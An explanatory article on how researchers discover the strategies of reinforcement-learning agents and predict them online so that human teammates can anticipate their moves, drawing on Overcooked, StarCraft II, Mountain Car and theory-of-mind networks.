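# Predicting an AI teammate's strategy in real time so that people can anticipate what it will do next

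## What it means to predict an AI teammate's strategy

In research on human-AI teamwork, strategy prediction means estimating how a machine-learned agent is going about a shared task while it is still acting, early enough for a human partner to use the estimate. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a character in a cooperative game or the driving system of a car. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. This training can produce skilled behaviour without any statement of what the agent will do next, so a person working beside it has to guess. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which is easier and safer to share a road with if other drivers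 know whether it will turn left or right. The proposal is to have a separate system predict what the agent will do and show the prediction to the person.

### Two cooks in a narrow kitchen

Many of the experiments use a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to test how well agents coordinate with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20. At every step, each cook moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or takes an "interact" action whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. Under the rules described in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention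 Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each cook also blocks the other from entering the square it occupies, and if both head for the same empty square at once, neither moves.

One of the original five layouts, Coordination Ring, is a corridor one square wide around a central counter, and both cooks must repeatedly travel between the bottom left corner and the top right. Suppose the agent is at the bottom left with an onion for the pot, while the person is at the top right and needs to go back to the bottom left for another onion. The agent can take the upper route (up the left side, then along the top) or the lower route (along the bottom, then up the right side). Each takes four moves. The person can take either route in the opposite direction.

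If the cooks choose different corridors, they pass each other freely. If both choose the upper one, then after one move each they face the same corner square, and neither can enter it. A person who then backs out and goes round the other way needs at least seven steps instead of four. Watching the agent closely avoids only part of this delay. The agent's first move reveals its route, but both cooks move at the same time, so the person has already moved too, and even turning back immediately makes the journey six steps. To avoid the whole detour, the person must know the agent's route before the first move. The cooks make this crossing many times in a 400-step game, so the extra steps can add up. Wang and colleagues begin with a similar problem, in which a human and a robot must swap places around an obstacle. Their model, trained on records of the robot's past behaviour, forecasts "left,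 up, left", which implies that the robot will take the top route.

### Policy, trajectory and strategy

A policy is the trained rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation, or state. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots)$.

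Strategy is a looser notion. It is a recurring way of doing the task that shapes many successive actions, such as "take the upper route and serve the soup". Researchers commonly represent it as a hidden variable $z$ that conditions the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), $z$ stands for such things as a partner's conventions, preferences or style of execution. How long a strategy lasts is a modelling choice. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) lets $z$ change only between interactions, whereas *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) allows several changes within a single game. Allowing changes within a game suits the ring kitchen better, since the agent may take a different route on every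 trip.

An observer who does not know $z$ can still weigh the possibilities. The forecast of the next action is then an average over strategies:

$$P(a \mid s, \tau) = \sum_z P(z \mid \tau)\,\pi(a \mid s, z)$$

Suppose that at the bottom left corner the agent moves up with probability 0.95 when following the upper route and 0.05 when following the lower one. If the two strategies are equally likely, the probability of "up" is 0.5, which doesn't help anyone anticipate the move. If the upper route instead has probability 0.9, the probability of "up" rises to 0.86. The same estimate of the strategy $z$ also makes the forecast for the rest of the trip more precise.

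However, few trained networks contain a component labelled $z$. The variable is mostly an observer's summary of regularities in the agent's behaviour, and how much it adds to the visible state depends on the network. If the policy always takes the same action in the same visible state, the state already determines the action, and $z$ is useful only because people cannot run the policy in their heads. If the network remembers earlier steps, $z$ can contain information that the visible state lacks. If a network without memory draws its first move at random, no one can predict that move better than its probabilities allow until it has been drawn.

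### Three things one might predict

Action prediction forecasts the agent's next few individual actions. Chung and colleagues define the target as

$$P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+L} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the present situation and action and $L$ is the number of steps ahead. The forecast in Wang and colleagues starts one step earlier, with $a_t$ itself, because a predictor outside the agent does not see the action that the agent is about to take.

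Event prediction asks only whether a stated event will happen within $L$ steps. Let $g(s, a)$ equal 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The target is then

$$P\big(g(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) = 1 \text{ for some } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \,\big|\, s_t, a_t\big)$$

For a car, the event might be running a red light within the next minute. In the kitchen, it might be the agent standing on the top left corner square within five steps.

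Strategy prediction estimates the hidden variable from everything observed so far:

$$P(z_t = k \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

where $k$ runs over the strategies on a list, here "upper" and "lower". When a system makes any of these forecasts during the task and revises it as new steps come in, the forecast is an online prediction.

With six actions available at each step, an exact forecast of the next five actions is one of 7,776 possible sequences, and it will be wrong if the agent pauses for one step, even if the agent takes the expected route. An event forecast can still be right despite the pause, but someone has to decide in advance which events matter. A strategy forecast in the ring kitchen has two possible answers and covers the whole trip, so it is the easiest for a busy person to use. It also depends most on preparation, because if the agent has a third habit, such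 as waiting in the corner until the person has moved, probabilities over "upper" and "lower" will be misleading however carefully the system computes them.

### Why having the policy does not settle the matter

It may seem that the owner of the agent could skip all this and read the answer off the policy. A policy gives the probabilities of actions in a situation that has already arisen. The later actions depend on later situations, and Chung and colleagues give this as the reason why even full access to the policy does not yield the forecast directly. For a policy without memory, the dependence looks like this:

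$$P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+L} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+L}} \; \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(s_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1})\, \pi(a_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k})$$

The owner can evaluate the factor $\pi$, but the other factor, the probability of each next situation, depends on the environment. On a road, the environment includes traffic and pedestrians. In Overcooked, the rules are fixed and public, so only the other cook's behavior is unknown. If an agent's policy is to go up when the corner is clear and wait when it is not, its next five actions depend on what the person does, even though the policy is fully known. Chung and colleagues note that a perfect simulator of the environment would make the calculation exact, but they consider this impractical in most settings.

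When the partner is human, showing them the forecast can change what the agent does. A person who sees the forecast "upper route" will head for the lower corridor, which changes the situations the agent meets. In the ring, this makes the forecast more likely to come true. But an agent trained to copy its partner's route might turn round and make the forecast wrong.

### Agents without a plan to announce

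Older planning software does not raise the problem in this form, because it typically produces the full plan before the first action. A classical planner receives a description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and computes a plan, which *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of applicable actions that turns the starting state into a goal state. An engineer can print this plan or draw it on the person's map. A policy instead selects one action based on the current state, then another based on the state that results. In the ring kitchen, the network's entire output may be a high probability on "up", with no mention of the upper route and no list of moves from which a person could work it out.

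The distinction between agents that plan and trained agents is not absolute. Carroll and colleagues built an agent that searches for the best joint plan for both cooks, carries out only the first action, and computes the whole plan again after observing the partner's move. That agent always has a plan to show, but the plan stays valid only while the partner follows it. Some trained agents also look ahead. Chung and colleagues distinguish agents that explicitly simulate possible futures before acting, agents that only behave as if they planned, and agents that show no sign of planning. An outside system can read the simulated futures of the first group, but for the other two it can use only the agent's behaviour and the activity of its neurons.

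### Two neighbouring problems

Most of the literature on predicting partners in Overcooked studies the reverse problem, in which an agent predicts a human. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the agent estimates which type of cook its partner is. At each step it compares the partner's action with what each type would have done, updates its estimate and chooses its own action to suit. Yang and colleagues extend the idea to kitchens where the partner is often out of sight. The same mathematics can be used to predict the agent almost unchanged, because $z$ can describe either cook, but the practical conditions differ. Engineers can collect as much behaviour from a trained agent as they like. Chung and colleagues generated 50,000 steps from each of their agents, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games between people for each layout.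 People also change their habits in response to a robot, whereas a deployed policy usually stays fixed. The agent is therefore in some ways easier to model. Making the forecast usable is harder, because a person has only a second or two to take it in, whereas a program can process a list of probabilities at every step. Wang and colleagues observe that few studies had tried to help the human in this way.

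Explaining an action after the event is also different from predicting it. An explanation of why the agent took the upper route may help the person understand the agent, and may even improve the next guess, but it comes too late to help on that trip. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) calls a plan explicable if it matches what the observer would expect given the goal, legible if it narrows down which goal the agent is pursuing, and predictable if it narrows down which plan the agent will follow towards a known goal. Predictability concerns the part of the plan that has yet to happen, so it has no meaning once the plan is over. In the ring kitchen, the person knows the goal and both routes are equally short and sensible, so either would be explicable, but neither is predictable before the first move. *Explicability?* surveys ways of making the agent's behaviour easier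 to read. An external predictor leaves the agent unchanged, which matters to a team that has bought its agent from somebody else or does not want to lose performance by retraining it.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers wanted machine partners to be predictable before deep learning existed. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together and named four requirements of joint activity: an agreement to cooperate, mutual predictability, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. They argued that people whose work is tightly linked can plan their own actions only if they can tell what the others will do, so machines must make their intentions and upcoming actions obvious to their teammates. As evidence, they cited highly automated flight management systems,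 which often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Human-factors researchers later organized much the same questions into a three-level model of transparency.

Klein and colleagues also identified two difficulties that still apply. The first is that people often predict a teammate by asking what they would do themselves, which seldom works with a machine. Carroll and colleagues cite an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which agents trained together came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. The second is that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable, because it keeps revising its response to its partner, as the newer Overcooked agents do.

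The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, took up part of the problem in January 2019 with a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. In the launch announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), DARPA asked for systems that continuously assess their own performance as conditions change and communicate it clearly to their human teammates. The announcement gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 percent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

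DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, lists four things that learning systems of the time could not communicate: their task strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, the factors that might influence their actions, and their likelihood of success under specific conditions. The programme wanted systems that could identify their own strategies and the situations in which each applied. A transcription of the solicitation, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, describes task strategies as generalized patterns of behaviour and gives a sample rule for a self-driving car: "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."

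A rule like that describes how the agent generally behaves. It prepares a passenger for the next dirt road, and it would help the cook in the ring kitchen if the agent chose its route based on something the cook could see. If the choice depends on something hidden, the person also needs to know which strategy the agent is using now. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) at SRI International, one of the programme's four contractors, extracted strategies from recordings of trained agents. One of their agents, playing the war game StarCraft II, would sometimes capture an aircraft base first and then use the aircraft to destroy the enemy's command centre. An observer who recognised that strategy at the first step would know a good deal about the rest of the battle.

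Getting such knowledge to a human partner takes several steps. Someone has to find and name the strategies the agent uses, which are rarely as simple as "upper" and "lower". A system has to estimate the current strategy, either from the agent's observed behaviour or from its internal computations. The estimate has to be ready before the action that matters and right often enough to be useful. A display has to convey it to someone whose eyes and hands are already busy. Even then, the person may ignore the forecast or spend more time reading it than the detour would have taken, so the last step is to compare how many soups teams make with and without the forecast.

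## Finding the strategies a trained agent uses

In the ring kitchen, anyone can list the strategies "upper" and "lower" by looking at the floor plan. In a larger task nobody starts with such a list, so researchers usually build one from recordings. They run the trained agent many times, group similar runs, and work out what the runs in each group have in common. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box. Clustering recorded behaviour does this, so a team can apply it to an agent it did not build.

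### From a battle to a row of numbers

The StarCraft II study by Sequeira and colleagues shows the whole procedure. The agent commands a small army at the bottom of a map and must destroy the enemy's command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there, and terrain blocks each of them with probability 0.5. Two guarded buildings stand halfway up the map, and capturing one usually brings reinforcements. The most valuable is the Starport, which appears in only some battles. It supplies aircraft that can fly over the terrain and that no enemy unit can shoot down.

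The researchers recorded 1,000 battles from each of three agents. The first was a scripted expert that followed six rules in order of priority, which gave them a known strategy to check their results against. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the third chose its actions at random. The expert destroyed the command centre in 52 percent of its battles, the trained agent in 13 percent and the random agent in 4 percent.

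At each step, a program computes 51 features. Of these, 25 describe conditions, such as whether enemy units are guarding the command centre, and 26 describe the army's behaviour, such as whether its aircraft are targeting the command centre. The program splits features with several values into true-or-false ones, so a battle becomes a table of true-or-false values with one row per step. Sequeira and colleagues call this table a trace. They chose the features using domain knowledge and the expert's own rules, so it is less surprising that the method later recovered those rules.

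Battles differ in length, so the traces need an embedding, a conversion into a list of numbers of fixed length. For the conditions, the researchers used discounted feature counts:

$$\psi_i(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\tau|} \gamma^t f_i^t$$

Here $f_i^t$ is 1 if feature $i$ is true at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. A feature that is true at step 10 adds 0.90 to the count, and one that is true at step 200 adds 0.13, so the count reflects roughly when things happened but does not record the order of events.

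For the actions, where order matters more, they adapted a technique that Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar (2016), in *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)*, had introduced to capture both short and long patterns in a sequence at low computational cost. Call a feature together with its truth value a symbol. For every ordered pair of symbols $u$ and $v$, the transform computes

$$\psi_{uv}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\Lambda_{uv}|}\sum_{(l,m)\in\Lambda_{uv}} e^{-\kappa|m-l|}$$

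where $\Lambda_{uv}$ contains every pair of steps with $u$ true at step $l$ and $v$ true at a later step $m$. With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the study, two events one step apart contribute 0.37 and two events five steps apart contribute less than 0.01. The result is therefore high when $v$ tends to come soon after $u$. Since "$u$ then $v$" and "$v$ then $u$" have separate entries, the embedding can distinguish attacking and then retreating from the reverse.

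Together the two parts describe each of the expert's battles with 4,179 numbers and each of the trained agent's battles with 5,365. The researchers then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with every trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They compared the results for two to ten groups using the Caliński-Harabasz score, which is high when groups are far apart relative to the spread within them. Four groups scored highest for both agents.

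### Describing a group in temporal logic

A cluster is still only a pile of recordings. To describe what its members share, Sequeira and colleagues filled in templates written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things are true. One template links a condition to an action:

$$\mathrm{F}\big(C \;\wedge\; \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{G}_{[0,d;\,r]}\,A\big)$$

F stands for "at some point", X for "from the next step" and G for "throughout". A trace satisfies the formula if condition $C$ arises at some point and action $A$ then occurs in at least a share $r$ of the next $d$ steps. The formula uses a share because trained agents act partly at random. An agent that attacks 95 percent of the time would fail a formula that required an attack at every step. A second template describes an action that continues until the agent reaches a goal.

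A program tries the available conditions, actions, goals and durations in these templates, which produces many formulas that are true but uninformative. To rank them, the researchers compared $p$, the share of the cluster's traces that satisfy a formula, with $q$, the share of the random agent's traces that do. Formulas with $p$ below $q$ drop out, and the rest receive the score

$$D_{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

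This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In one of the expert's clusters, for example, enemy units guarded the command centre in 66 percent of battles, compared with 49 percent for the random agent, and that fact alone scores 0.06. The formula in which ground units then stand still for 200 steps scores 7.27, because 34 percent of the expert's traces satisfy it and almost none of the random agent's do. This expert deliberately waits when its rules offer no good attack.

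The clearest result comes from a cluster of 207 of the expert's battles. Once friendly aircraft were present, they targeted the command centre for 60 uninterrupted steps. The formula describing this behaviour had a satisfaction rate of 1.00 in the cluster and 0.00 for the random agent. The difference is partly because the random agent obtained aircraft in only 5 percent of its battles. Still, the formula matches one of the expert's rules. Replays showed that the expert had first captured the Starport, then left its ground units where they were and attacked by air. A human partner who knew this could leave the command centre to the aircraft once they appeared.

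The trained agent's battles formed four less tidy clusters, of 535, 158, 2 and 205 battles. The cluster of 158 resembles the expert's air attack, but only 39 percent of its traces satisfy the formula requiring the aircraft to attack for at least 90 percent of the next 100 steps. In the largest cluster, the army usually tried to capture one of the lesser buildings and then wandered around the centre of the map. In the cluster of 205, the army lost all its units while trying to capture a building.

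The researchers declined to interpret the cluster of two, and their table of formulas appears to swap it with the cluster of 205. Two traces can produce only satisfaction rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the formulas listed for the cluster of two include rates such as 0.96, while those listed for the cluster of 205 have only 0.5 and 1. If the clusters are swapped, some of the trained agent's highest scores, including a rate of 1.00 against 0.00, are based on only two battles and need to be interpreted cautiously.

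### Landmarks and branching points

Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed a way to find the moments when a person needs to know which strategy an agent is following. They studied tasks that a person and one or more robots can complete in several ways. In one task, two players in a maze must each collect a jewel from behind a door that opens only while the other player stands on a button. A strategy here covers both players, because it specifies who fetches a jewel first and who holds the door open.

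Each recorded run has a strategy vector, a list of numbers that summarizes how the players coordinated. In the maze task, the vectors came from a model trained on recordings of pairs of people. For the second task, in which three agents cross a space without colliding, the researchers ran a game-solving program from 500 varied starting positions. They grouped the vectors using k-means clustering, which divides points among $k$ centres. They chose $k$ by silhouette analysis, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This gave three strategies in the crossing task.

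They then looked for landmark states, which are situations that every run of a given strategy passes through. In the ring kitchen, the top left corner is a landmark of the upper route. A few landmarks can represent a whole run, so the researchers had ChatGPT write a sentence of fewer than 15 words about what happens between one landmark and the next. They later tested these explanations with people.

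Landmarks describe a strategy once the players have chosen it. To find the situations in which the choice shows, Pandya and colleagues defined strategy-critical states as those where the $k$ strategies call for clearly different actions:

$$\mathcal{SC}_\pi = \Big\{ s \;:\; \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_j)\big) > t \Big\}$$

The average is over all pairs of strategies, and the researcher sets the threshold $t$. For example, an agent at the bottom left of the ring kitchen moves up with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05 under the upper route, and these probabilities are reversed under the lower route. The divergence between the two strategies is $0.9 \ln 19$, or 2.65, in either direction. Comparing a strategy with itself gives zero, so the average over the four pairs is 1.32. When the agent is facing the pot and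 holding an onion, it takes the same action under both strategies, so the average is close to zero.

Most of the states the researchers found this way were branching points, the last situation the strategies share before the players commit to one. A warning is most useful just before a branching point, when the person can still act on it and does not have to remember it for long. At the pot, knowing the agent's route does not change what the person should do at that moment. One step after the branching point, the warning comes too late for the person to avoid the detour entirely.

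The formula can give a high value in places that one of the strategies never reaches, such as the top left corner for an agent on the lower route, so an engineer should keep only the states that several strategies visit. It also measures how much the agent's actions differ, but not whether the difference affects the person. For example, an agent that could put a dish down on either of two counters might be at a strategy-critical state that its partner can safely ignore.

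Branching points also make prediction harder. If two strategies look identical until they diverge, the agent's behaviour before that point on the current trip gives no evidence about which one it will follow. The predictor then needs other information, such as the agent's habits on earlier trips or its internal computations.

### Letting a network organize the behaviour

Hand-written features require someone who already understands the task. Another approach is to cluster an agent's latent space, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) applies this to Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car in a valley must often roll back up one hill to gain enough energy to climb the other. Remman and Lekkas ran a trained policy from 100 starting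 situations and recorded the 64 values in the network's second-to-last layer at every step. They compressed these values to 13 dimensions, cut each run into segments wherever its path through those dimensions turned sharply, and grouped similar segments. A single run can therefore pass through several clusters, each representing a way of handling one part of the problem.

Clustering activations requires access to the network, and activations close together may still lead to different behaviour. When Remman and Lekkas clustered the original 64 values without compressing them, one cluster contained at least three combinations of movement and acceleration. Compression gave finer clusters, but the researchers did not determine why it helped.

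*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* starts from recorded behaviour and trains a second network, a variational autoencoder, to find the structure. An encoder reads 50 past steps of a cook's observations and actions and compresses them into a vector $z$ of eight numbers. A decoder receives $z$ and the current observation $o_t$ and predicts the cook's next 50 actions, about five seconds of play. Training maximizes

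$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid\tau_{t-h:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid z,o_t)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau_{t-h:t})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $h$ and $H$ are the numbers of past and future steps. The first term is high when the forecast is accurate. The second keeps the vectors close to a simple reference distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. K-means then divides the vectors into clusters.

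This objective suits the purpose better than general similarity because a vector used to predict future actions must retain the information that distinguishes them. The decoder receives the present situation separately, so $z$ needs to encode less about the kitchen. The decoder also estimates $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, which the formula for strategy-critical states requires. However, the recordings came from a population of agents, many of them trained with different preferences about tasks such as washing plates, so the clusters may represent types of cook more than strategies that one cook switches between. To list one agent's strategies, an engineer would have to train the autoencoder on recordings of that agent alone.

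### Putting names to clusters

Neither latent-space method produces names, and a message such as "cluster 7" does not help a busy cook. Several projects from 2026 use language models to do the naming. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, clustered the internal activations of GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. For each of the larger clusters, they gave a second model the five samples nearest the centre, each a short video with its instruction. This model wrote a sentence about each sample and then condensed the five sentences into one label. To check the label, they used CLIP, a model that compares text with images, to measure how well it matched the video frames in the cluster. A label such as "the arm moves" could match every cluster equally well, so a stricter check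 would test whether the label helps someone sort new runs correctly.

Small samples add to the risk. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) labels each cluster of a language-model agent's outputs from three examples, and in its demonstration three of the five clusters contained only one output each. *Vero* (2026), which catalogues reasoning habits in a model that answers questions about images, guards against this by discarding any cluster that appears fewer than ten times, then having the language model GPT-4o name the rest. In *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), the researchers read examples themselves and merged clusters whose solutions used the same general procedure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) refers to clusters by number in its statistics, so its analysis does not depend on the names being right.

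Researchers can also name strategies before looking for them. In *SAT-RTS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote readable rules that label recurring action sequences in small StarCraft II battles. For example, "focus-fire" means that several units are attacking one target. Each label's meaning is clear from the start, but the rules can recognize only tactics that the researchers thought of. Labeling also has to be fast if the labels are to appear during the task. *Taxi* (2026) uses text patterns or embeddings to assign an agent's steps to clusters that already have descriptions, without calling a language model at each step.

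### When a cluster is not a strategy

Clustering whole episodes works badly for an agent that changes its approach mid-episode. In a 400-step game in the ring kitchen, an agent might take the upper route on half its trips and the lower route on the rest. Its games would all look similar, and no cluster would correspond to either route. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that patterns over a whole battle may not match the purposeful sequences within it, and they suggest splitting battles at key decision points. But the random agent they use as a baseline may never reach those points.

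Shorter units avoid the problem. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) clustered the individual states of a simulated running robot and found phases that recur in a nearly regular order, although some can lead to more than one next phase. *Divergent Paths* (2026) similarly groups the single steps of language-model agents, so that each run becomes a path through a network of clusters. But a state or a step is often too small to count as a strategy, and someone still has to decide which sequences belong together.

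The number of clusters is also a choice, and the studies make it in different ways:

| Study | What it groups | How it sets the number | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and colleagues | Whole battles | Highest Caliński-Harabasz score | 4 for each agent |
| Pandya and colleagues, crossing task | Strategy vectors of whole runs | Silhouette analysis | 3 |
| Remman and Lekkas | Segments of runs | Density thresholds computed from the data | 17 without compression, 42 with it |
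| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Vectors summarizing 50 steps | Silhouette analysis | 11 in one kitchen |
| Yasui and colleagues | Single states | Most predictable next cluster | 10 |

Putting everything into one cluster would make the next cluster perfectly predictable but wouldn't distinguish one behaviour from another, so the criterion used by Yasui and colleagues may be less suited to forecasting than it sounds. Wulff and colleagues obtained averages of about 7 to more than 15,000 clusters from the same 24,000 samples, depending on how they prepared them. The best evidence that a statistical criterion can find a useful number of clusters comes from the cooking agents, which were trained to adapt to their partner's cluster. The agent scored 866 with the 11 clusters that silhouette analysis recommended, compared with 741 with 8, 725 with 14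 and 651 with one. That test covered one kitchen and measured how well an agent used the clusters, whereas a person might do better with three that are easy to remember.

A cluster may also reflect the agent's circumstances more than its decisions. One of the expert's StarCraft clusters consists of battles with a clear path to the command centre, and another consists of battles with a blocked path and no Starport. Sequeira and colleagues deliberately included conditions in the embedding to see which circumstances lead to which behaviour. But a human partner needs a live prediction only for choices that vary on the same map. Running the agent repeatedly from one starting position would reveal these choices. Pandya and colleagues' maze comes close to such a test because its starting position never changes.

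Finally, some behaviour has no strategy behind it. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the trained agent's wandering to indecision, since no formula set it apart as purposeful. In Mountain Car, Remman and Lekkas found a run in which the car accelerated towards the goal, then turned back for more speed. An observer who took the opening move for a direct climb would have made the wrong forecast. Forcing the car to accelerate the other way for the first step raised its total reward from 17 to 22, which suggests that the opening move was a mistake.

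A predictor can allow for such cases by keeping a separate category for behaviour that fits nothing on the list. *Divergent Paths* groups leftover steps this way, whereas Remman and Lekkas assigned every leftover segment to its nearest cluster. With a separate category, a display can show people that the agent's current behaviour matches no known strategy, but the category can grow very large. When *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tried a clustering method that leaves out poor fits, it left out 77.1 percent of the material.

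## Predicting from the agent's observed behaviour

A list of strategies helps the person only if a second system can identify, during the task, which one the agent is following. A behaviour predictor does this without needing access to the agent's network. It forecasts what the agent will do from what a spectator could see, such as where both cooks are, what they are carrying and what they have done so far.

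### Theory-of-mind networks

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for people's ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to model artificial agents in a comparable way, from their behaviour alone. One of their aims was to build a system that could help people understand opaque agents.

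ToMnet has three parts. A character net converts recordings of the agent's earlier episodes into a list of numbers, $e_{\text{char}}$, that summarizes the agent's usual behaviour. A mental-state net reads the current episode up to the previous step and produces another list, $e_{\text{mental}}$. A prediction net combines both lists with the present situation $x_t$ to estimate the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$. The prediction net also forecasts which object the agent will collect and which squares it will visit. In the ring kitchen, the character net could detect the agent's habit of taking the upper route, while the mental-state net would track the current trip.

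The researchers trained ToMnet on many agents, each time giving it a few recordings of an unfamiliar one and scoring its forecasts. In this way the network learns how agents of a given kind usually behave, and how far to revise that expectation after watching one of them. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. After $N$ observed moves, of which $n_a$ were move $a$, the best possible forecast is

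$$P(a) = \frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + N}$$

where $\alpha$ is small if agents in the population have strong favourites and large if they spread their moves evenly. Suppose an agent has moved left once. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the probability that it moves left next is 0.96, but with $\alpha = 3$ it is only 0.25. ToMnet's forecasts came close to the best possible ones for the population it had trained on. They were worse for agents from a different population, although a network trained on a mixture of populations learned to handle both.

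A harder test used agents that had learned by reinforcement learning to reach a target in a maze and then collect a preferred object. Some could not see the maze, some saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. ToMnet was given no information about which group an agent belonged to, but its predictions differed between the groups as they should. For example, it predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and then turn. It also separated the agents without memory into two clusters, one following walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. The researchers had not known that these agents used two different strategies.

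ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, while the agents saw at most part of it. If objects changed places outside an agent's view, the agent carried on as if they hadn't moved, and ToMnet learned to account for this in its predictions. A human partner who can see that an object has moved might easily guess wrong, because the agent may still head for the old place.

Later networks extended the design. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which also infers the social ties between agents and predicts with over 80 percent accuracy where an agent wants to go. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an Overcooked agent with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens and also had it predict the game's next state. That state depends partly on the partner, so the network has to anticipate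 the partner's move. It predicted AI partners' movements well above chance. Their study also shows why a predictor has to know which agent it is watching. In one layout, when a cook holding an onion stands below the right-hand pot and faces left, some of their trained agents prefer to move left, while others prefer to move up or use the pot.

### A predictor for one particular agent

Wang and colleagues took a narrower approach and trained each predictor on a single target agent, the one a person was about to work with. They paired this agent with a copy of itself, to see how it behaves with a familiar kind of partner, and with three saved versions of each of ten other trained agents. Because human partners differ in skill, they chose versions that earned 35, 70 and 100 percent of each agent's best reward. With each of the 31 partners, they varied which cook the target agent played and whether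 the partner acted with some randomness. They recorded five runs of 800 steps per combination, for a total of 496,000 steps.

For each forecast, the predictor receives the current state and the last ten steps of the game. An image-processing network turns each state into a list of features. The researchers took this network from another agent they had trained, so they did not need access to the target agent's internals. They combined the features with both cooks' actions and passed the sequence to a four-layer transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to one another. A final layer gives a probability for each of the six possible actions at each of the next three steps, starting with the action the agent is about to take.

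The games with people ran at five steps a second, so the predictor's ten-step memory covers two seconds. The predictor can detect that the agent is stuck behind someone, but it has no equivalent of ToMnet's character net, so it has no record of which route the agent took on its last few trips.

### Why separate forecasts can contradict each other

Three actions chosen from six allow 216 possible sequences. Wang and colleagues did not estimate a probability for each sequence. They trained the network to predict each position separately, by maximizing

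$$\sum_{(H, s_n, y)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{3} \log F_\theta^{(i)}(y_i \mid H, s_n)$$

where $H$ is the recent history, $s_n$ the current state, $y_i$ the action the agent really took at position $i$, and $F_\theta^{(i)}$ the probability the network gave it. The outer sum runs over the recorded examples. The network now needs 18 output numbers instead of 216, and the researchers describe the result as an approximate solution. But the outputs no longer show which actions belong together.

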